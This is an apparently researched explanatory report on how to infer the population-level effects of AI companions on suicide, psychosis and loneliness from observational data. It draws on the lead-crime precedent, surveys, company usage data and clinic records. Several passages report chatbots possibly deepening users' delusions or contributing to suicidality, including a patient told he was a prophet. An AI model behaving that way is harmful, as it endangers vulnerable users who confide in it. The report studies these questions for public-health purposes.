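# Inferring population-level effects of AI companions on suicide, psychosis and isolation from observational data

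## The question and the lead-crime precedent

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for that purpose, but many people use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in much the same way, often without intending to. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a Stanford workshop co-organised by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". This definition suits public health better than a list of apps would, because someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may be just as exposed as someone who pays for a virtual girlfriend.

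Nobody yet knows whether this use raises or lowers the rates of suicide, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions or hallucinations) and social isolation in a whole population. There are reasons to suspect either. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and journalists have described people whose delusions grew in long conversations with a chatbot. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) gathered 119 articles on such harms, and they caution that the individual cases do not represent the population or establish a cause. But Linthicum lists reduced loneliness and support for people who lack other options among the possible benefits, and treats the net effect on society as an open empirical question.

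### How many people use chatbots this way

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). According to Pew Research Center polling, 49% of US adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). About a quarter of Americans use one daily (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

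Far fewer say they use one for company. In February 2026, 10% of US adults told Pew that they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% that they used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). A much larger number appears in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which counts 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". But that definition takes in anyone who has used a language model for amusement, and two thirds of the group had done so. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot for companionship when lonely, which comes to about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure. (Then again, 38% of the same group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, which would nearly double it.)

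"Adoption" can mean the half of American adults who have ever tried a chatbot or the one in twenty-five who use one for companionship, and an argument that switches between the two can be wrong by a factor of twelve. Young people report more companion use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% said they had used AI as a companion.

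### A comparison with a world nobody can observe

The population-level effect of chatbots on suicide is the difference between the actual suicide rate and the rate the same population would have had in the same year without chatbots. The second rate, called the counterfactual, cannot be observed. The previous year's rate is a poor substitute because unemployment, drug supply, health services and much else may have changed since then. Every method for estimating the effect relies on finding another group, place or period whose suicide rate can plausibly stand in for the counterfactual.

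The effect has two parts, one for users and one for everybody else:

*change in the population rate = (share using × average effect on users) + spillover onto non-users*

This decomposition is true by arithmetic, whatever effects chatbots have. Each person either uses chatbots or does not, so the change for the whole population is the average of the changes in the two groups, weighted by their size. The spillover term is therefore the share of non-users multiplied by the average effect on them. Chatbots could affect non-users in several ways. A teenager who confides in a chatbot instead of a friend may leave the friend lonelier. A man who calms down with a chatbot's help at two in the morning may spare his sister a sleepless night.

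A hypothetical example shows how the terms combine. A country of ten million adults has 1,500 suicides a year, or 15 per 100,000, and one million of the adults use AI companions. Suppose 10,000 of these users are in a fragile state, and the chatbot raises their yearly risk of suicide by one in 1,000, causing ten additional deaths. Suppose it also gives the other 990,000 users a little comfort, which lowers their yearly risk by one in 100,000 and prevents about ten deaths. The country still records about 1,500 suicides, and the population-level effect is about zero.

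Suppose AI companions cause ten suicides and prevent ten others. The families of the ten who died can find the transcripts and go to court, but the ten who were saved cannot know it, so no journalist can interview them. Genuine case reports can therefore accumulate even when the net effect is zero or beneficial, and a flat national suicide rate does not rule out deaths that a safer product would have prevented. Whether a product has caused deaths and what its net effect is are separate questions, and both matter for policy.

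Without the comfort, the average effect on users would be one additional death per 100,000. Because only a tenth of adults are users, the national rate would rise by 0.1, from 15.0 to 15.1. If there were also a spillover onto the nine million non-users, a tenth as strong per person, it would add nine deaths to the ten among users. A study that looked only at users would miss nearly half of the additional deaths.

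People's own reports suggest that chatbots ease loneliness for some users and worsen it for others. Of the 496 Americans polled in Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 10% said that talking with chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% that it had worsened it and 45% that it had made no difference, while 40% had never talked with one. This is weak evidence about effects, because respondents, like researchers, cannot observe how lonely they would have been without chatbots. Still, it makes it risky to assume that all users respond alike.

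The terms of the identity also change as use spreads. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that internet use is associated with better wellbeing where few of a person's peers are on social media, and with worse wellbeing where many are. This finding is correlational and concerns social media. If companions behave similarly, though, the average effect on users at 4% adoption would be a poor guide to the effect at 40%, and the effect on later users could even have the opposite sign from the one a careful trial found in early users.

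### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

Comparing people who use AI companions with people who do not is the obvious approach, but it cannot by itself show what effect the companions have. In Gallup's survey, the young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led these young people to AI, whether AI had altered their social lives, or whether other circumstances had caused both. Each of these explanations would produce the same percentages.

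If loneliness comes first, the association reflects reverse causation, meaning that the outcome causes the exposure. The problem is at least as bad for psychosis. A person in the early weeks of a psychotic episode may sleep little, withdraw from friends and become absorbed in one idea, and a chatbot is available all night to discuss it. Heavy use will appear in the log before the diagnosis even if the illness caused all of the use. The chatbot might also have made the illness worse, and the log alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

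Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both chatbot use and the outcome. Gallup found that young people with no trusted adult outside the family were more likely to lack each kind of friendship it asked about. Not having such an adult might also lead some of them to use a chatbot. Loneliness and companion use would then be correlated even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers can adjust for a confounder they have measured by comparing only people who are alike in that respect, but they cannot adjust for those they did not think to ask about.

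People choose whether to use chatbots, and those who do differed from non-users beforehand, a form of confounding called selection. Age is the clearest example. One in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, a larger share than among older adults, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Psychosis most often begins in early adulthood, so users would show more new cases than non-users even if chatbots were harmless. Selection can also make chatbots look safer than they are. In Elon University's survey, 32% of people with postgraduate education counted as companion users, against 25% of those with a high school education or less, and better-educated people tend to have lower suicide rates already. Even the direction of the net bias is hard to predict from first principles.

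### Finding a better comparison

A randomised experiment removes these problems by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot. Researchers can run one for a few weeks with hundreds or thousands of volunteers. But suicides are rare and spillovers reach people outside the trial, so to measure them researchers would have to give chatbots to some whole regions and withhold them from others for years. That leaves observational data, meaning data on people or places whose exposure the researcher did not assign.

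Observational data come close to an experiment when an event outside the researcher's control changes exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. This is called a natural experiment. For example, a court might order a company to withdraw its companion app from one province because of a data protection dispute. The residents would not have chosen to stop, and the order would have nothing to do with self-harm rates there. Researchers could learn more from what happened next in the province than from comparing people who quit on their own, who may have quit because they felt better.

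Suppose that hospital visits for self-harm in that province then fall from 50 to 46 per 100,000. That fall might have happened anyway, so the researcher compares it with the change in a neighbouring province that kept the app, where visits fell from 52 to 50. Subtracting the second fall from the first leaves a fall of two per 100,000 that the withdrawal might explain. This method is called difference-in-differences. The two provinces need not start at the same level, because the method compares only changes. It does require parallel trends, the assumption that visits in both provinces would have changed by the same amount had the app stayed in both. Nobody can check this directly, because it is again a claim about the counterfactual. Researchers usually check whether visits in the two provinces moved together in earlier years, which helps but would not reveal a new crisis line that opened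 in one province in the month of the court order.

### The lead-crime hypothesis

Researchers have spent decades on a similar question, whether childhood exposure to lead increases crime. According to the lead-crime hypothesis, described in Brookings' *New evidence that lead exposure increases crime*, lead harms young children's learning, attention and impulse control, which later leads some of them to commit crimes, especially violent ones. Leaded petrol was the main source for many years. The US government ordered refiners to cut the lead from 1975 and all but eliminated it with a further cut in 1985 (Hall, 2013, *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*). Crime fell steeply from the early 1990s, when children who had grown up with less lead were reaching the age at which people commit most crime. The hypothesis would also explain the long rise in crime before 1990.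 But no one could test it by experiment, because that would have meant exposing randomly chosen children to lead. The children with the most lead in their blood also tended to have poor schools, food and health care, any of which might have led to crime. Economists therefore looked for natural experiments, such as cities where acidic water happened to draw lead out of the pipes.

Three of the disputes that followed are likely to return with chatbots. Comparisons of states and countries attributed a very large share of the change in crime to lead, whereas studies that followed individual children found a much weaker link. Sceptics suspected an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring effects on individuals from associations between group averages. Crime may fall in the places that lost the most lead even if the people who avoided exposure are not the ones committing fewer crimes. Researchers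 also disagreed about timing. Lead was phased out of petrol nationwide within about a decade, while abortion law, policing and imprisonment were also changing. The case for lead therefore depends heavily on whether crime fell further where lead had fallen further some twenty years before, and on how freely analysts may choose the length of the delay. Critics also raised the possibility of publication bias. If journals prefer striking results, the published studies will on average exaggerate the effect of lead, even when each is competently done.

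Researchers have used many study designs to examine whether lead exposure increases crime, so the lead literature offers a rare chance to see how much the answers can differ when only the method changes. It is a less reliable guide to the effects of chatbots, which are in some respects harder to study.

Hall asks for evidence that lead and crime go together, that the influence runs from lead to crime, and that nothing else explains the link. The second condition was easy to meet because a conviction at twenty cannot raise a person's blood lead at age three. With chatbots, use and distress can begin in the same week, and each may increase the other. The third condition is also harder to meet for chatbots. Toddlers did not choose their exposure to lead; it depended partly on poverty, which sorted them into more and less contaminated neighbourhoods and which researchers can measure, at least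 roughly. Datasets seldom record why one lonely person opens a chatbot and another phones a relative. Lead also had no plausible benefit, so there was little risk of benefits and harms cancelling out in the average.

The delay of about twenty years made lead difficult to study. Chatbots may be easier, because if a companion can push someone towards suicide or away from it within weeks, the effect of a sudden withdrawal should show up quickly in the records. A slower effect, such as one on adolescents who learn friendship partly from software, would take years to appear, too long for anyone to have seen it yet. The software will have changed by then. Lead in petrol was the same element in 1950 and 1975, but companies keep changing what their chatbots do. Diel and colleagues describe an October 2025 update in which OpenAI added protections to ChatGPT, and early independent tests that still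 pointed to risks afterwards. An estimate from one year's users may therefore describe a product that is no longer available the next year.

Finally, a laboratory can measure lead in blood, or in a shed baby tooth years after the exposure. Chatbot use also leaves a record, but the companies hold it, and it doesn't separate companionship from other uses. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, whom Mills Rodrigo interviewed, describes a "relational drift" in which people start using a chatbot for work or errands and gradually begin talking to it about their lives. Someone partway through that drift might honestly answer either yes or no to a survey question about companionship.

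## Measuring chatbot use, suicide, psychosis and isolation

Estimates of chatbot use for any purpose disagree. Pew found that 49% of US adults have ever used a chatbot, but Mills Rodrigo cites another recent survey in which 52% of Americans used one every week. Weekly users cannot outnumber people who have ever used a chatbot, so the two surveys must have reached different people or asked different questions. Microsoft estimates from its own software that 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures.

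### Sources of data on chatbot use

A large advantage of surveys is that researchers can ask people what they use a chatbot for, but the answers depend on the wording. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, asked new patients at a German psychotherapy clinic whether they had ever used an AI chatbot "to consult it about mental health". Of the 812 who answered, 30.1% said yes. Exposure varied widely among these users. Of the 217 who also gave a frequency, 32% reported a single use and 14% daily use. Another 236 patients skipped the question. Diel and colleagues predicted from their age, sex and diagnoses that 29.5% of them were users too. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a prediction cannot detect people who skipped the question because the answer embarrassed them.

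National surveys also include few people from some states. A sample of 5,000 American adults would contain about nine people from Wyoming and about 580 from California. If 23 of those Californians (4%) used chatbots for companionship, the true share for California could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 5.6%.

Company records cover far more people. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's estimates for every US county. The October release of OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT messages up to September 2026, and in June Anthropic (2026) published an analysis of Claude conversations.

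| Source | What it counts | Finest geographic detail | Companionship separate from work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National surveys | People who report using chatbots | Country, perhaps the largest states | Yes, if the questionnaire asks |
| App and web traffic | Estimated downloads, visits or active users of a product | Usually country | Only for dedicated companion apps |
| Search data | Searches for a term as a share of all searches | State or metropolitan area | Only for dedicated companion apps |
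| Misra and colleagues (Microsoft) | Share of people aged 15–64 using AI, mostly from computer records | US county | No |
| OpenAI | Messages per person (as a rank) and share of messages by topic | US state | Partly |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations for work, study or personal use | US state | Partly |

Microsoft's county figures need the most care, although they seem well suited to comparing places. Misra and colleagues start with records of which Microsoft users, mostly on desktops and laptops, open ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and similar services. They adjust for phone ownership and internet access and scale the results to a national total. Many counties have too few users for a reliable figure, so a statistical model also uses data from neighbouring counties and the rest of the state, along with the county's age mix and how urban it is. The estimate for Harding County in New Mexico,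 which has 635 residents, comes almost entirely from this additional information.

To test the model, Misra and colleagues removed one state at a time and predicted AI use in its counties from age and urban character, using relationships learned in the other states. Across 1,602 large counties, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates. They take this as evidence that the model generalises, but it also means that estimated AI use is largely determined by where young, urban people live. American suicide rates are higher in rural areas, so a simple comparison of counties would make chatbots seem protective even if they had no effect. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that there are no independent county data to check the estimates against. Microsoft's country-level series also has gaps, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative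 AI* (2026) repeats the company's caution about limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

OpenAI's data come closer to separating purposes. The topic "self-expression" combines chitchat, relationships and personal reflection, and games and role play, according to the data guide that OpenAI issued with the first release. This topic differs from companion use. It includes someone playing a text adventure and probably leaves out someone asking how to get through a panic attack, because self-care falls under "practical guidance". The guide describes a worldwide sample of 100,000 messages a month, so a small state's share for one topic rests on few messages, and OpenAI also adds random noise for privacy. OpenAI (2026) excludes users who declare an age under 18, although some of the best-known lawsuits concern teenagers.

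OpenAI publishes states' use per person only as a ranking, so the first and tenth states could differ by 2% or by 50%. The same is true of the country data in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Ranking by messages also combines the number of users with how much each one writes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, so a state could rise in the ranking without gaining users.

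Anthropic sorts conversations by purpose and released breakdowns by country and region in January (Anthropic, 2026). However, Claude's users are unusual, and the most common tasks mostly involve coding. The weekly pattern in the June analysis is more useful here. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turned from business correspondence towards uses such as emotional support and medical questions. Weekend and late-night use might therefore track companionship better than total use does, and companies could publish it by state.

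Anthropic's and Microsoft's data differ on which states use AI most. California, Washington DC and Utah had the highest use of Claude relative to population, according to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025). On Microsoft's measure, Maryland leads with 36.3%, followed by Utah and Texas, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026), while Fortune (2026) gives California 34.1%. An estimated effect on suicide deserves little weight if it changes sign when a researcher replaces one company's figures with the other's.

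Someone who downloads Replika or searches for it is probably interested in companionship, which one cannot assume of a visitor to ChatGPT. But app traffic and search data for companion apps miss everyone who confides in a general-purpose assistant, and searches also rise when a lawsuit is in the news.

### How random error shrinks an estimate

Suppose a researcher wants to know how an extra hour of companion use a week affects loneliness, but people misremember their hours. If the errors are random, and unrelated to both true use and loneliness, then on average

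*estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + E)*

Here V is the variance of true use, a measure of how much it differs from person to person, and E is the variance of the errors. Errors make recorded use vary more without changing how lonely people are, so each recorded hour seems to matter less. If V and E are equal, the estimated effect is half the true one. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

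Surveys often record companion use as yes or no. Because users are rare, a few errors can greatly distort comparisons between users and non-users. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people use a companion. A survey identifies 40 of them but also records 48 of the 950 non-users as users because they once chatted idly with ChatGPT. Fewer than half of the 88 recorded users actually use a companion, and the difference in loneliness between recorded users and recorded non-users will be only about 44% of the true difference.

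Researchers who argue that measurement error must make their estimates conservative are assuming that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. After a psychotic episode, a patient's relatives may search the previous months for a cause and remember chatbot use that a healthy person's family would have forgotten. Errors of this kind exaggerate the association between chatbot use and psychosis.

### Why total chatbot use is a poor stand-in for companion use

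Total chatbot use can be treated as companion use plus a very large error. Suppose that, across counties, companion use has a standard deviation of one percentage point and use for all other purposes has a standard deviation of six. Then V is 1 and E is 36, and by the formula, the estimate would be 1/37 of the true effect, or less than 3%. A study of total use could easily find no effect even if companions had a substantial one.

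This calculation is generous, because it assumes that other uses vary at random. Misra and colleagues find more AI use in counties with many jobs in finance, health care, information and professional services, and less in those with many jobs in manufacturing, farming or mining. Of the 15 counties with the highest use, 13 are in the top 5% for their share of 18- to 24-year-olds, usually because they have a college. Average use is 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. A law firm that buys licences for its staff can raise a county's AI use considerably without changing how lonely anyone is. A county with many law firms also differs from a mining county in income, age, gun ownership and access to doctors, all of which may affect suicide.

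This would matter little if companion use were the same fraction of total use everywhere, but nobody has shown that it is. Diel and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt it. Patients who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health were more likely than other patients to be in education (20% against 6%) or unemployed (21% against 14%), and unemployed people don't contribute to a county's office use.

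### How error in area averages can inflate an estimate

The yes-or-no errors that shrink a comparison of individuals can have the reverse effect in a comparison of places. Say that 4% of adults in one state and 8% in another use companions, and that this raises the second state's suicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000. The true effect is 0.1 for each percentage point of use. Now suppose that a survey misses half the users in both states, and so records 2% and 4%. The researcher divides 0.4 by a difference of two points instead of four and gets 0.2, twice the true effect. In general,

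*estimated effect = true effect / (S + C − 1)*

where S is the share of users whom the survey records correctly and C the share of non-users whom it records correctly. The formula assumes large samples and the same error rates everywhere. In the example of 1,000 people, S was 0.80 and C was about 0.95. Such a survey would cut the estimated effect to 44% of its true size in a comparison of individuals, and inflate it by a third in a comparison of states. False positives add almost the same amount to every state's figure, while missed users bring the states closer together.

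Microsoft's figures may contain an error of this kind. If 52% of Americans use chatbots, and Microsoft's figure of 33% understates use by the same proportion in every state, then an effect per percentage point calculated from Microsoft's data will be about 58% too large. Multiplying that effect by Microsoft's national share would still give the right total number of deaths, but multiplying it by a survey's count of users would give too many. In small areas, random sampling error also shrinks the estimate, so it can be hard to tell whether the result is too high or too low.

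### What lead researchers could check

*Environmental Policy as Social Policy?* (Reyes, 2007), which linked childhood lead exposure to violent crime, measured exposure as the grams of lead in a gallon of petrol in each state. This is an indirect measure of the lead in a child's body, but a national health survey had taken blood from 9,372 people between 1976 and 1980, and Reyes could match each sample to the petrol sold in that state and month. Each additional gram per gallon was associated with 3.3 more micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. From this relationship Reyes could predict a fall of 3.4 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 1980, about half the actual fall of 6.5. The blood samples therefore showed that petrol lead was a valid measure of exposure, and roughly how incomplete it was.

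The same check showed that air monitor readings were a much worse measure. The monitors recorded the lead people breathed, but in most states they covered less than half the population, and many went in and out of operation. Among children under six, 10% more lead in the air went with about 1.1% more lead in the blood. When Reyes adjusted for permanent differences between states, national changes from year to year, and the children's age, race, sex and family income, the figure fell to 0.06%. After the same adjustments, 10% more lead in petrol went with 5.5% more lead in the blood. Comparing changes within states removes much of the true variation in exposure (V) but leaves most of the error (E). Difference-in-differences studies of chatbots will have the same problem if they rely on noisy yearly figures for each state.

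Chatbot research has no equivalent of the blood samples yet. Anthropic has come closest, by linking the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a random sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. Its published results concern work, and around 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs. But a company could use the same method to ask a broader group about companionship and compare their answers with their actual use. That would let researchers estimate S, C and E, which they now have to guess.

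### Suicide

Random error in measuring an outcome is less harmful than random error in measuring exposure, because it usually makes an estimate less precise without shrinking it. Outcome errors that change over time, differ between places or depend on chatbot use are more serious because they can bias the estimate.

*Pain in the Nation* (Warren and Battle, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in the United States in 2024, about 14 per 100,000 people. The age-adjusted rate, which removes the effect of changes in the population's age mix, was 3% lower than in 2023. Figures for 2025 were still preliminary in June 2026.

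A death enters these statistics as a suicide when a coroner or medical examiner decides that the person intended to die. This may take months if the decision depends on toxicology results or a police investigation, so early counts for recent months tend to be too low. Someone who checked them soon after a chatbot company introduced a safety feature could mistake the undercount for a fall in suicides. In England and Wales, a coroner must complete an inquest before the death can be registered, and official statistics count deaths by year of registration. The standard of proof can also change, as it did in 2018, when the High Court lowered it for suicide conclusions in England and Wales from "beyond reasonable doubt" to the balance of probabilities.

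Intent is hardest to establish in drug deaths, which officials may record as accidental or undetermined. Warren and Battle count 79,384 fatal overdoses in 2024, a rate 26% lower than in 2023. If 5% of these deaths were unrecognised suicides, the true number of suicides would be about 4,000, or 8%, higher than the recorded number. If the share was also 5% in 2023, unrecognised suicides fell by about 1,300 between the two years. As a share of suicides, that drop is nearly as large as the recorded fall in the suicide rate, but it would be unrelated to chatbots and missing from the suicide statistics. Researchers can partly guard against this error by repeating their analysis with undetermined deaths and accidental poisonings included.

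Chatbots might also change how officials classify a death. A conversation about wanting to die is evidence of intent, much like a suicide note. If investigators find such conversations on the phones of people whose deaths they would otherwise have ruled accidental overdoses, recorded suicides among chatbot users will rise without any additional deaths.

Death records offer the geographic detail that surveys lack, but with about 49,000 suicides a year nationally, the average county has only about 16, and many have one or none. In *Socio-Spatial Patterns of Suicide Mortality in the United States*, Tiwari, Rahimian and colleagues (2026) assembled 40,794 yearly county observations from 2010 to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. They studied whether suicide rates were higher in counties with strong Facebook ties to high-rate counties. The association became about 60% smaller when they used age-adjusted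 rates. Age should matter at least as much in a study of chatbots, because chatbot use varies so closely with it.

### Psychosis

Psychosis has no record as complete as a death register. Researchers usually count first episodes, the people who develop it for the first time in a given year. The total number of people living with a psychotic disorder is less informative because most of them fell ill before chatbots existed. In a 2019 meta-analysis of research published between 2002 and 2017, Jongsma and colleagues estimated about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year, roughly twice the American suicide rate.

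The measured rate of new psychosis cases depends on where researchers look for them. Simon and colleagues (2017) searched the records of large US health systems, including emergency departments and general practice, and estimated 86 first presentations per 100,000 people aged 15 to 29 each year. This differs from the specialist-clinic estimate partly because of age and partly because many people with psychotic symptoms never reach a specialist clinic. Both estimates predate ChatGPT, and the United States has no yearly national count to update them. The Nordic countries can track hospital diagnoses through their registers.

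Even a complete record of treatment would lag behind the illness. In a trial at 34 American clinics, Addington and colleagues (2015) found that half the patients had been psychotic for more than 74 weeks before they received adequate treatment. If someone's delusions began in a conversation with a chatbot in early 2026, the first diagnosis might not appear until the second half of 2027. A change to a chatbot could therefore affect users within days but show up in records spread over several years.

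Diagnosis codes add further uncertainty because doctors may record the same first episode of psychosis as a brief psychotic disorder, a delusional disorder, mania or schizophrenia, and often revise the diagnosis later. A study that counted only schizophrenia would miss many of the cases journalists have described, in which people had elaborate delusions but few other symptoms. Health systems are also moving from the tenth to the eleventh edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which defines some of these disorders differently.

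Clinicians' awareness is changing as well. Shaddy Saba, a social work researcher whom Mills Rodrigo interviewed, urges clinicians to ask patients about AI use. This is sensible for treatment, but researchers have begun to search clinical notes for mentions of chatbots, and those mentions will increase as more clinicians ask, even if the number of such cases stays the same. Counting all first episodes, whether or not the notes mention AI, mostly avoids this problem. But families who have read about "AI psychosis" may bring a relative to hospital earlier, and a well-designed chatbot may persuade a frightened user to see a doctor. Either would raise the number of treated cases even though people were getting better care.

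### Loneliness and time alone

Isolation can mean feeling lonely or having little contact with other people. Someone may feel lonely in a marriage or content after a weekend alone. Researchers measure loneliness and lack of contact differently, and chatbots could reduce one while increasing the other.

Large surveys often measure loneliness with a three-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Respondents report how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores one to three points, and researchers commonly classify people who score six or more out of nine as lonely. The items don't use the word "lonely", which many people are reluctant to apply to themselves. But the companionship item was written when only people and perhaps pets could provide companionship. A Replika user might now answer "hardly ever" because the app is always there. Their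 score would fall, but it would be unclear whether they felt less lonely or had read the question differently.

In a Pew survey from September 2024, 16% of US adults said they felt lonely or isolated all or most of the time. Using data from 2014 to 2023, the World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that loneliness affects about one in six people worldwide. The figures are close but come from different questions, so a researcher cannot combine them into a trend.

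Time-use diaries measure people's contact with others. Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey ask people what they did the previous day, activity by activity, and who was with them. Using these diaries, Kannan and Veazie (2023) found that Americans' average time alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 333 in 2020, though the pandemic inflated the 2020 figure. The 2025 World Happiness Report includes data from the same survey showing that about one in four Americans in 2023 had eaten every meal alone the previous day, 53% more than in 2003. Most of that increase came before ChatGPT was released.

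A one-day diary is too short to show whether a particular person is isolated, but diaries from thousands of people give good averages. They do not depend on how someone interprets the word "companionship", and they count an evening with a chatbot as an evening alone. A widower who talks to a chatbot for two hours instead of watching television alone will report the same amount of time alone as before, and perhaps less loneliness. If he talks to it instead of visiting his brother, his time alone will go up by two hours, but his loneliness score may still improve.

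## What case reports, company counts and clinic records can show

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and die by suicide at the US rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year. Then about 14,000 of them will die by suicide each year, or 270 a week, even if the chatbot has no effect. Many will have used it shortly before they died. If users open it on half of all days, about 7,000 will die on a day when they opened it or would have, purely by coincidence.

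*I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) describes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar calculation. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, supposed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500 a week who might have talked to it and died anyway. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. This assumes that users have the same suicide risk as everyone else, and someone can use ChatGPT for years without mentioning suicide to it. Because the calculation includes only people who died, it cannot show how many others ChatGPT helped to survive. It also cannot show how many of the 1,500 ChatGPT harmed.

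By December 2025, public reports had linked 11 suicides since March 2023 to chatbots, according to Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an article by the social work professor Stacey Freedenthal. Coincidence would produce hundreds a week, far more than 11 in almost three years. The low count doesn't rule out that chatbots contributed to those 11 deaths. It also sets no upper limit on the deaths chatbots have caused, because a death is counted only if somebody finds the conversation, thinks it mattered and makes it public, and nobody knows how often that happens.

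Freedenthal compares chatbot use with therapy. About 10% of Americans who die by suicide saw a mental health professional in the week before. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 48,789 suicides in 2025, and 10% of that is nearly 5,000. Suicidal people have good reason to see a therapist, so few people would conclude from this that therapy causes suicide. Suicidal people may have similar reasons to open a chatbot at night.

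Case reports have sometimes been enough to expose a dangerous product. In 1961, doctors suspected the sedative thalidomide after seeing a small number of babies with severely shortened limbs, a defect otherwise so rare that even a few cases needed an explanation. Suicide and psychosis are far too common for a few cases among chatbot users to show that chatbots are dangerous. Even if coroners searched the phone of every person who died by suicide, they would need to know what share of them would have used a chatbot anyway. About half of American adults have used one, so finding a chatbot on 40% of the phones might only reflect how common chatbot use is. The expected share also depends on age, because young adults use chatbots most, while CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* reports the highest suicide rates among people aged 80 and over.

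### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

OpenAI can search conversations that never reach a coroner or journalist. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two figures represent 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

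These numbers are so large mainly because ChatGPT has so many users. To tell whether 0.15% is high, we would need to know how many similar people are planning suicide in an ordinary week. The CDC estimates that 4.6 million American adults planned a suicide attempt in 2024, a little under 2% of all adults. If each of them spent one month of the year planning, about 0.15% of adults would be planning suicide at any one time, which is close to OpenAI's figure. If the planning lasted a week, the share would be about 0.03%, and if it lasted three months, 0.4%. So ChatGPT's users could be more suicidal than other people, less so, or the same. The comparison is also limited because most ChatGPT users live outside the United States, and some people who plan suicide will not tell a chatbot.

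The detection method adds error. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 200 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 160 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others will flag about 660 people, or 0.07% of users, and about three quarters of those people will be false alarms. A classifier that misses most real cases could produce the same percentage. OpenAI publishes no error rates for these estimates and warns that later ones may not be comparable because its methods keep changing.

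OpenAI could make the estimates much more informative by running one unchanged classifier over several years of conversations, which would at least show whether the share is rising. To learn about effects, researchers would also have to find out what happened to the people it flagged and compare them with equally distressed people who had no chatbot. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, points out that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, which is a reason to have outsiders choose the comparison.

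### Searches of clinic records

Clinic records have two advantages over news reports. A clinician has examined the patient, and researchers know how many patients' records they searched. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025) examined the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched the 10.7 million notes written about these patients in that period for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read all 181 notes independently and then settled their disagreements. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The main problem was delusions for 11 of these patients, suicidality or self-harm for six and an eating disorder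 for five.

They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their illness or for company, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. The counts of 38 and 32 don't show that harm slightly outweighs benefit, because clinic records are more likely to capture harm. A nurse has more reason to write down that a chatbot told a patient he was a prophet than that it kept him company. The records also leave out anyone who felt so much better after talking to a chatbot that they never saw a psychiatrist.

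The 126 patients are 0.23% of the total, while surveys reviewed by Diel and colleagues suggest that a quarter to a half of respondents use chatbots for their mental health. Some of those surveys covered only chatbot users, and the Danish study period began before ChatGPT existed. But if even 5% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot in this way, that would be about 2,700 people, and staff would have noted it for fewer than one in twenty of them. The Danish researchers warn against reading their results as a rate, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots.

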